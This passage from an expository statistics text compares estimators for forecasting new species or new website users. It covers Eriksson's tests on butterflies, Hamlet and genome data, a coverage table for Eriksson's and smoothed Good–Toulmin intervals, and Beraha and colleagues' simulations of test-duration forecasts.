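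The models' forecasts of total visits have been compared with fewer other methods. Masoero and colleagues tested forecasts of total visits two to five weeks ahead on 50 experiments, and wrote that no alternative method was available. One alternative is to assume that activity will continue at the pilot's rate. The running example had 3,000 visits in its first week, so this method forecasts 3,000 for week 2, while the visit-count model forecasts about 3,157. Comparing the accuracy of the two methods would show whether the more complicated model is much better for this purpose.

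### Tests on other kinds of data

Eriksson compared a different set of methods on datasets of butterflies, words in *Hamlet*, genome fragments, simulated packs of trading cards and messages on a social network. No method was best on every dataset. Eriksson's own estimator generally did well, and the simple power-law estimate φ₁/S fairly consistently beat the maximum likelihood version. Polyanskiy and Wu's estimator did poorly on *Hamlet*, and the software sometimes found no solution for it.

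Eriksson also included a method that estimates the total number of species and used its estimate as the forecast. It did poorly when the follow-up was short, as we'd expect, because most of the unseen species would not appear that soon.

The choice of data can also favour one method over another. Eriksson used only part of the messages and genome fragments so that enough would remain to be discovered, and acknowledges that this put the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator at a disadvantage, because it does well when almost nothing is left to discover. Shuffling the messages changed the ranking of the methods, so tests on shuffled data can't replace tests on data in its original order.

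### Interval coverage

Coverage is the percentage of intervals that contain the true number. If a method's 95% intervals are reliable, their coverage should be about 95% over many tests. Eriksson measured coverage for pilots with an expected 1,000 observations, using an interval that allows for chance variation but ignores bias. The table shows results for five of the eight populations.

| Population | Eriksson's weights, r = 2 | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, r = 2 | Eriksson's weights, r = 5 | Smoothed Good–Toulmin, r = 5 |
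|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surnames | 95% | 48% | 95% | 0% |
| Words drawn at random from *Hamlet* | 95% | 86% | 96% | 15% |
| 10,000 species, frequency proportional to 1/rank | 96% | 77% | 95% | 1% |
| 10,000 species, frequency proportional to 1/rank² | 95% | 93% | 95% | 90% |
| 5,000 equally common species | 95% | 79% | 78% | 10% |

Across all eight populations at r = 5, coverage ranged from 78% to 96% for Eriksson's estimator, from 67% to 97% for a version of Polyanskiy and Wu's estimator, and from 0% to 90% for the smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator.

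The smoothed estimator fails because it is biased. With 1,000 observations it uses three coin tosses. At r = 2 it counts 87.5% of the rarest species, but at r = 5 it counts only 64%. When most species are rare, as with surnames, the forecast is so far below the true number that an interval based on chance variation can't include it. The fourth population has few rare species, so the bias matters much less there.

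Eriksson's estimator also has a bias, which shows in the 78% for equally common species. The bias was small enough to ignore for the more natural populations. All of these tests used independent draws from a fixed population, so they don't show how the intervals would perform on a website with promotions, new sign-ups or groups of users who arrive together.

A useful interval needs high coverage, but it also needs to be narrow, because an interval from zero to a billion users would always contain the true number. Beraha and colleagues compared the coverage and width of intervals from their two ways of forecasting how long a test will take, direct simulation and the quicker band method. They used 500 simulated data sets with 14-day pilots and targets of 1.5, 2 and 5 times the number of users already seen.

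For the two lower targets, when the tail was heavy (τ of 1 or less), the direct simulation's 95% intervals contained the truth almost exactly 95% of the time. The band's intervals were wider and contained it more often than that. With a somewhat lighter tail (τ = 1.2), the direct simulation's coverage fell to 90% for 1.5 times the pilot and 85% for double the pilot, while the band's extra width kept its coverage at about 93%.

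Both methods became unreliable when the target was five times the number of users in the pilot, and also when τ = 1.4, where reaching a target can take hundreds or thousands of days. In those cases, their 95% intervals contained the true date between 60% and 90% of the time, even though nobody in the simulated population joins, leaves or changes their habits.
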